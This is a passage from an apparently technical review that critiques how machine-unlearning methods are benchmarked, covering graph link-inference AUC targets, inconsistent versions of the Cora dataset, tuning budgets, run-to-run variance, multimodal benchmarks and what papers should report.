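| Gradient ascent | 0.779 | 0.449 | 0.767 | 0.628 |
| SCRUB | 0.747 | 0.457 | 0.766 | 0.625 |

Links of low centrality were easier to identify for every method on every graph. On most graphs, the AUC was about 0.75 to 0.85 for these links and 0.38 to 0.64 for central ones. More natural deletions fell in between. Removing links within one research community in DBLP gave an AUC of 0.68 for the retrained model.

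D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods fail to protect links of low centrality. But the attack worked just as well on the model retrained from scratch without those links. The attack must therefore have used the rest of the graph or the nodes' features, so its success is not evidence that the other models failed to unlearn.

An AUC well below 0.5 also indicates a leak, because an attacker can reverse the ranking, which turns 0.38 into 0.62. The most extreme case was a linear network on Flickr, where LinkTeller scored 0.06 against the retrained model. An attacker who reversed that ranking would distinguish the deleted links with an AUC of 0.94.

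### Is 0.5 the right target?

Lethe treats an AUC of 0.5, the level of random guessing, as ideal for all its attacks. Of these, Link Stealing separated the methods most clearly. The attacker compares the class probabilities that the model gives to two nodes and, if the probabilities are similar, guesses that the nodes were linked. The table shows results on ogbn-arxiv for high-centrality links.

| Model | Accuracy | Link Stealing AUC |
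|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.1% | 0.833 |
| Retrained | 53.3% | 0.833 |
| IDEA | 53.3% | 0.833 |
| SSD | 52.5% | 0.826 |
| UNSIR | 50.8% | 0.804 |
| SCRUB | 43.6% | 0.786 |
| GNNDelete | 22.6% | 0.682 |

Given one deleted link and one unlinked pair, the attack correctly identified the deleted link 83 per cent of the time, even with the retrained model. This is probably because papers usually cite others on the same subject. A model that classifies papers well gives such papers similar probabilities, whether or not it was trained on the citation between them. Two papers picked at random are usually about different subjects, so their probabilities are less similar.

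Under this standard, a method can score better by damaging the model. GNNDelete came closest to 0.5 on ogbn-arxiv because its model could hardly classify papers any more. On Amazon Computers, the original model scored 0.525 and the retrained one 0.587, so leaving the model unchanged would count as better forgetting than retraining it.

D'Angelo and colleagues defend their target by separating the question of whether the model behaves like a retrained one from the question of whether an attacker can still find the deleted links. The second question is reasonable for a user who wants to hide a friendship, since a correct guess exposes the friendship whatever the guess was based on. But deleting that link from the model may not protect the user. If the two people share a workplace and 30 friends, an attacker can guess from the remaining data that they know each other. An AUC of 0.833 is a fair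 warning about privacy on such a graph, but it doesn't measure how well a method unlearned.

The benchmark by Jain and colleagues also treats 0.5 as ideal, and one of its attacks can reward a method that does nothing. The attacker compares the model's outputs before and after unlearning and guesses that the nodes with the largest changes are the deleted ones. If the attacker ran both models on the same graph, a method that did nothing would produce no changes and score a perfect 0.5. Retraining can do worse on attacks of this kind. In *Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction* (2025), the AUC for one retrained network on Citeseer was 0.07 away from 0.5. In *GraphToxin* (2025), retraining consistently gave the attacker a higher AUC. Some approximate methods that passed the same test were still vulnerable to a stronger attack, which reconstructed the deleted part of the graph.

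One remedy, which *CUNO* uses for node deletion, is to measure how far the attack score is from the retrained model's score instead of from 0.5. By the raw attack score, gradient ascent and ETR seemed to forget more than retraining did, but both had badly damaged the model. The adjusted score counts any excess over retraining as an error.

Another remedy is for the researcher to have the attacker distinguish deleted links from real links that the model never saw, much as image researchers compare forgotten photographs with unseen ones. Lethe instead compares deleted links with random unlinked pairs, which differ in subject as well as in whether the model trained on them. With unseen links, both groups would consist of papers that cite each other. If the researcher chose the deleted links at random, a retrained model should score close to 0.5, and a higher score for an unlearned model would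 be evidence of a remaining trace. Lethe's software already allows this comparison, but the main results do not use it.

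## Why are results on different datasets and models hard to compare?

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one, instead of with zero or chance, removes one common error from unlearning tests, but it doesn't make results from different datasets comparable. How far a model has to change to match the retrained one depends on the data, so a method that changes the model only slightly can rank high on one dataset and low on another.

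### An invented reversal

Suppose method A trains a model a little further on the retain set, while method B trains it aggressively to misclassify the forget set and then repairs the damage. A researcher tries both on two photograph collections, one with ten classes and one with a hundred, removing a random tenth of the training images each time. The distance in the table is the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set, plus the same gap on the test set, in percentage points. The figures are made up.

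| Model | Ten classes: forget set | Ten classes: test set | Ten classes: distance | Hundred classes: forget set | Hundred classes: test set | Hundred classes: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 93% | 6 | 98% | 60% | 38 |
| Retrained | 93% | 93% | 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Method A | 97% | 93% | 4 | 92% | 60% | 32 |
| Method B | 80% | 91% | 15 | 68% | 57% | 11 |

Method A did better on the dataset with ten classes and method B on the one with a hundred, although each method behaved much the same way on both. Method A changed the model slightly, which was nearly right for the ten-class dataset, where the model had little to forget. Method B changed the model a lot, which was too much for the ten-class dataset but about right for the hundred-class one.

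Averaging does not settle the matter. The average distance is 18 for A and 13 for B, so B looks better. If the researcher first divides each distance by the original model's distance, to allow for how much there was to forget, A averages 0.75 and B 1.4, so A looks better. (On ten classes, B ends up 2.5 times as far from the target as the untouched model.)

### Several graphs called Cora

Two papers can also use the same name for different data. Papers describe the citation graph Cora as having 2,708 or 19,793 nodes and 5,278, 5,429 or 10,556 links.

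The figure of 10,556 is exactly twice 5,278. Graph networks usually pass information both ways along a link, so software often stores each link once per direction, and some researchers count both entries. The figure of 5,429 is probably 151 higher than 5,278 because it counts two citations when a pair of papers cite each other, while the lower figure counts one link. OpenGU, by Fan and colleagues, uses 5,278. The version with 19,793 papers is a different, larger graph with 70 subject classes instead of seven.

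Counting each link twice can make an experiment wrong, as well as a table. If a program deletes 5 per cent of the 10,556 entries at random, it will usually remove only one of a link's two copies. About 13 links would disappear completely, and about 500 would still carry information in one direction.

Researchers also train on different shares of Cora. Some use 140 papers, 20 from each subject, and others use 80 or 90 per cent of the graph (2,166 or 2,437 papers). Deleting "10 per cent of the training nodes" could therefore mean removing 14, 217 or 244 papers. Each labelled example affects the model more when there are only 20 per subject.

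Studies also use the same image collections differently. Cadet and colleagues set aside 7,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for choosing settings, so their random tenth is 4,250 images instead of 5,000. *MUBox* uses only the first 50 of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes. The target accuracy on forgotten images, set by a retrained model, also varies. On CIFAR-100, Cadet and colleagues' retrained ResNet-18 classified 55 per cent of them correctly, while the target for Zhao and colleagues' network on a random forget set would be about 75 per cent.

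### Different deletions from the same data

*MUBox* tests six kinds of forget set on the same model: random images from one class, random images from all classes, a whole class, the images the original model fits best, those it fits worst, and images that an attacker has poisoned. No method, including the winners of unlearning competitions, worked consistently across all six. Success at removing poisoned images depended heavily on the type of attack.

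The names for these sets can mislead. *MUBox* uses "worst case" for unlearning to mean the images that the model fits best, and "best case" to mean those it fits worst. The "best case" images may resemble the strongly memorised ones that Zhao and colleagues count as hard, since both tend to be unusual. Results also depend on the size of the request, and requests in recommendation benchmarks have often been unrealistically large.

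### A new architecture usually brings other changes

In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities. They removed all the training photographs of one person at a time, for five people, and ran everything ten times. The table gives the unlearned model's accuracy on new photographs minus the retrained model's, in percentage points, so zero is the target.

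| Method | ResNet-18: forgotten person | ResNet-18: other people | Vision transformer: forgotten person | Vision transformer: other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | +29.2 | +2.5 | 0.0 | −22.7 |
| Bad Teacher | +0.3 | −2.4 | +17.9 | −0.9 |
| UNSIR | +89.4 | +2.5 | +35.5 | −0.3 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | +2.6 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| SSD | +2.0 | −9.1 | 0.0 | −2.4 |

Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set and the original model on everything else. With ResNet-18, it came much closer to the target on the forgotten person than further training did. With the vision transformer, further training matched the target and Bad Teacher did not, but further training did so only by making the model much worse at recognising everyone else.

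This reversal may be due to pretraining or image size rather than the design of the network. The team trained ResNet-18 from scratch on images 32 pixels wide. The vision transformer had been pretrained on a large collection of other images, and the team fine-tuned it on images 224 pixels wide.

### How much tuning each method gets

Most unlearning methods have settings that the user must choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A researcher who spends much more time adjusting these settings for a new method than for the methods it is compared with will probably find that the new method performs better.

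In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet and colleagues compared 18 methods under the same conditions, including seven from the 2023 NeurIPS competition. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace, a set of face images that the model sorts into five age groups. They tested ResNet-18 on all five datasets and a small vision transformer on all but UTKFace, which makes nine pairings of dataset and architecture. For each method in each pairing, they ran three automatic searches of 100 trials each to find good settings, then applied the method to ten models with different starting weights. This produced about 50,000 unlearned models in total.

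Fanchuan, which won the competition, was less consistent in these tests than its win suggested. Cadet and colleagues sorted the methods in each of the nine pairings into a leading, a middle and a trailing group. On closeness to the retrained model's accuracy, Fanchuan was in the leading group in six pairings and the competition's runner-up, Kookmin, in eight. On resistance to a membership inference attack, Fanchuan was in the leading group in five and Kookmin in all nine. Fanchuan was never in the trailing group on either measure.

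Further training on the retain set, one of the simplest methods, was also in the leading group for accuracy in eight pairings. Gradient ascent, another common baseline, was in the trailing group in seven, so beating it alone is weak evidence that a new method works well.

Kookmin's good record did not carry over to the session-based recommendation models that Lubitzsch and colleagues tested.

*Deep Unlearn* gives each method an equal search for settings, but it chooses them partly by comparing each trial with a retrained model, which a company that unlearns to avoid retraining would not have. *MUBox* instead uses the settings from each method's original paper. *Deep Unlearn* is therefore the better guide to what a method can achieve, and *MUBox* is the better guide to what a user gets by following the instructions in the method's original paper.

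Changing a single setting, such as the learning rate, can change how unlearning methods rank. Khan and colleagues tested six methods at three learning rates on models that answer questions about pictures. On one set of questions, further training on the retain set came closest to the retrained model at the highest rate, GradDiff at the middle rate and SalUn at the lowest. The rankings at the highest and lowest rates had a correlation of −0.60 on those questions and −0.55 on another set of questions, where −1 would mean an exact reversal.

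### Different measures, different winners

The *Deep Unlearn* results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Model | Retain set | Forget set | Test set | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 98% | 56% | 73% |
| Retrained | 100% | 55% | 55% | 49% |
| Fanchuan | 98% | 54% | 55% | 54% |
| Kookmin | 91% | 38% | 38% | 50% |

Kookmin, the most consistent method overall, lost 17 points of test accuracy here, while Fanchuan's accuracy almost matched the retrained model's. The attack was slightly more successful against Fanchuan. A hospital that needs accurate diagnoses and a company worried about leaks could reasonably choose different methods from this table.

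Cadet and colleagues also counted how often each method was on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method beat it on both accuracy and privacy. The competition's third-placed entry ranked first by this count, reaching the frontier in four of the nine pairings, while Kookmin never reached it. A method can be near the top on both measures every time and still miss the frontier because another method is always slightly ahead.

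Some measures hardly separate the methods. In the ResNet-18 experiment by Andreou and colleagues, the average distance between the weights of the unlearned and retrained models was between 31.5 and 32.3 for all six methods. But the methods' gaps in accuracy on the forgotten person ranged from 0 to 89 points.

Lower accuracy on the forget set can also be a good or bad sign, depending on how much unlearning has damaged the model. Khan and colleagues produced 234 unlearned models, of which 170 still answered at least 70 per cent of the retained questions correctly. Among those 170, lower accuracy on the forget set generally meant a closer match to the retrained model's accuracy on the forget and retained sets. Among the other 64, it meant a worse match, because their accuracy was already below the retrained model's.

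Accuracy and internal activity gave conflicting results even for the undamaged models. Unlearning brought 132 of the 170 closer to the retrained model in accuracy on the two sets, but moved 159 further from it in internal activity. A study that measured accuracy could therefore report that unlearning mostly works, while a study of the same models that measured internal activity could report that it is mostly worse than doing nothing.

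### Chance, and the spread of retrained models

Part of any difference between two methods is luck. If a model has a true accuracy of $p$ on some kind of image and the researcher tests it on $n$ of them, the typical error in the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model's true accuracy is 90 per cent, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 0.4 percentage points on 5,000 images, 3 points on 100 and 7 points on 18.

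Andreou and colleagues removed a random 0.1 per cent of their celebrity photographs, which gave a forget set of 18 images. Over ten runs, the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set had a standard deviation of 34 points for random labels on ResNet-18 and 38 for SSD on the vision transformer. The small forget set cannot explain all of this variation. Each run also changed the starting weights, the order of the training data, the photographs chosen and any random steps in the method, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

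After unlearning with SSD, the model's test accuracy was on average 54 points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 46. SSD probably made the model far less accurate in some runs and barely changed it in others. A paper based on a single run might have reported either outcome as typical.

The retrained models vary too. Cadet and colleagues ran a simple membership inference attack on ten CIFAR-100 models retrained without the forget set. The attack still labelled a tenth of the forget set's images as training data for all ten models. Random guessing would do that for only one image in 1,024. The attack evidently labels some images as training data whether or not the model was trained on them. If it labels the same images that way after unlearning, that doesn't show that the unlearning method failed.

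Because equally valid retrained models can lie far apart, Lubitzsch and colleagues conclude that a large distance between an unlearned model and one retrained model does not prove that unlearning failed. This is partly why ERASE counts customers who still see sensitive items instead of measuring distances between models.

That objection is decisive against comparisons with a single retrained model, but it is weaker against comparisons with several. If ten retrained models differ from one another by about two points, an unlearned model three points from their average has done fairly well, and one 15 points away has not. Khan and colleagues had only one retrained model for each pairing of model and dataset, so they could not check their distances this way.

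### Attempts at common ground

*MUBox* reviews 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers, published between 2019 and 2024. Fifteen reported experiments without releasing code, and six were purely theoretical. Of the 28 that came with code, only 12 had full instructions for running it. *MUBox* therefore puts 23 methods, including full retraining and SISA, into one program with 11 measures.

MU-Bench covers more kinds of data. According to Cadet and colleagues, it has nine datasets of images, text, speech and video, and its evaluation does not use retrained models. It gives every team the same forget sets and trained models to start from.

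*ERASURE* (D'Angelo, Savelli and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that handles images, tables, text and graphs. A single file specifies the dataset, forget set, model, methods and measures, so another team can repeat the experiment by running the same file. Dorna and colleagues provide similar shared software for language models, with five datasets and six architectures.

Shared code removes many accidental differences between experiments, because every team can load the same version of Cora, delete the same nodes and calculate accuracy in the same way. But shared code cannot make a badly chosen dataset informative, and an error in it would affect everyone who uses it. Results can also depend on the hardware. *SUPREME* can divide the work among several processors, but the results do not exactly match those from a single processor, so its published experiments used only one.

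By contrast, *REMEDI* (Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues, 2026) studies one realistic use in detail, using 39,250 hospital records from a Boston medical centre. A language model reads what doctors knew when a patient was admitted and predicts which of ten common diagnoses apply, such as diabetes or heart failure.

The benchmark has three kinds of forget set. The first contains 64 to 512 randomly chosen records, to imitate deletion requests from individual patients. In the second, half of the records resemble others that stay in the training data, for example in the patient's age or time of admission. The third contains a percentage of the whole training set, which a hospital might need to remove when its data-sharing agreement ends.

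One patient can have several of the ten diagnoses, and some tend to occur together, such as diabetes and coronary artery disease. Training a model to be wrong about one patient may damage what it has learned about how these diagnoses are connected. Sharma and colleagues tested four methods, including gradient ascent and SCRUB, and found them largely unsuited to this task. Most image benchmarks would not reveal this weakness, because each image has only one label.

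### Checking the test before ranking the methods

Khan and colleagues propose that researchers check whether a test works before they use it to rank anything. They have three checks.

The first check is whether the model learned the forget set. Its accuracy on that set must be at least 15 points higher than the retrained model's, the two models must score within three points of each other on the retain set, and no question may appear in both sets. The second check is whether the scoring program distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. One lenient program accepted any reply that contained the right letter. When the questions were given without their answer options, an untrained model scored 87 per cent against the right letters and 84 per cent against deliberately wrong ones.

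The third check is whether the training code does what the researcher intended. Khan and colleagues deliberately put mistakes into their own code. With correct code, the model's accuracy on the forget set rose by 31 points more than its accuracy on other questions. When they trained for one pass through the data instead of several, the difference was 2 points. The program finished normally both times, so the user got no warning that the model trained for one pass had almost nothing to forget.

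Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the 15-point limit is a judgement. They chose it because each forget set has 100 questions, which makes 15 points roughly three times the typical error. One of their pairings of model and dataset reached 14 points, and they left it out instead of lowering the limit. Failing the checks is a good reason to ignore the ranking, although passing them does not show that a method works.

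### When the data join pictures and text

MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented people with portraits and written profiles, failed the first check. Before unlearning, the model answered 18.9 per cent of the questions about the people it was supposed to forget, and the retrained model answered 6.2 per cent. With 100 questions, a gap of under 13 points is too small to rank six methods.

This verdict applies only to one way of training the model. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used MLLMU-Bench with the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Before unlearning, the model answered 56.8 per cent of that paper's picture questions about the forget set. The two teams trained and questioned the model differently, so neither figure is the benchmark's true starting point.

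Li and colleagues also used CLEAR, which likewise tests whether a model has forgotten people in both pictures and text. The table shows how two of their methods performed on Qwen2.5-VL, a model with three billion weights, when removing 5 per cent of the data.

| Model | MLLMU-Bench: forget set | MLLMU-Bench: retain set | CLEAR: forget set | CLEAR: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.2% | 37.7% | 72.3% | 73.4% |
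| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 32.0% | 32.8% | 27.7% | 23.0% |
| NPO | 37.6% | 36.2% | 7.4% | 9.4% |

Gradient ascent had lower accuracy than NPO on the MLLMU-Bench forget set, but NPO had lower accuracy on the CLEAR forget set. Neither method was selective, since accuracy on the retain set fell almost as far as accuracy on the forget set, or further, on both benchmarks. The reversal therefore only shows which method damaged the model more on each benchmark. With LLaVA, NPO had the lower accuracy on both forget sets, so the reversal does not hold for every model. The table has no retrained model, which would show how low accuracy on the forget set should be.

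### Why one score for every data type would mislead

*ERASURE* reports NoMUS, the combined score for accuracy and privacy that Choi and Na used on faces, for one dataset of each type.

| Data | Original | Retrained | SSD | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table: Adult | 0.916 | 0.924 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| Images: CelebA | 0.918 | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.949 |
| Text: AG News | 0.796 | 0.907 | 0.817 | 0.887 |
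| Graphs: BBBP (molecules) | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.896 |

SalUn leads on three data types and SSD leads on graphs. The graph result is weak evidence that SSD suits graphs, because the original model already scores almost the same there as the retrained one. SSD's lead of 0.004 is also smaller than the variation between SalUn's three runs. AG News is the only dataset where the original and retrained models' scores differ much, and SalUn closes most of that gap.

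On Adult, SSD left the accuracy gaps the same as in the original model to three decimal places. It apparently changed nothing that mattered, yet D'Angelo and colleagues list it as 39 times as fast as retraining. Averaging the four rows would hide this result and also give a method credit for the easy parts of each dataset.

Averaging scores across more benchmarks would mix different goals, and no choice of weights would make the result measure a single quantity. A score of 25 per cent is the target on WMDP's questions about biological weapons, but on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 it means the model is broken. ERASE counts customers who are still shown alcohol, while UnlearnCanvas counts pictures in which a classifier no longer recognises a style. On many graphs, accuracy barely changes whatever the method does. A model that scores well on a text benchmark can still give answers it was meant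 to forget when the questions are reworded.

### What a paper needs to report

A reader can compare two results only if both papers give enough detail about the following:

- **The data.** For Cora, this means the number of papers, the number of links and whether each link counts once or twice, and which papers are in the training set. For any dataset, it includes what the researchers left out or set aside.
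- **The forget set.** A list of the deleted examples is better than a percentage, because two random tenths can differ in difficulty.
- **The model.** The paper should name the architecture, say whether the model had already learned from other data, and give its accuracy before unlearning.
- **The tuning.** Readers need the number of trials for each method, including the old ones, and whether the search used a retrained model.
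- **The reference scores.** The original and retrained models belong in every table, on every measure. Without the first, nobody can tell whether a method beat doing nothing, and without the second, nobody knows the target.
- **The spread.** The paper should give the variation over several runs of each method and over several retrained models, and say what changed from run to run.
- **The separate measures.** A combined score is useful only alongside its parts and the rule for combining them.
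- **The time.** The figure should include preparation, such as dividing a graph into shards or searching for settings.

Some of this requires a lot of computing. A team that cannot retrain ten models can still publish its code, its list of deleted examples and its saved models, so that others can run the missing comparisons.
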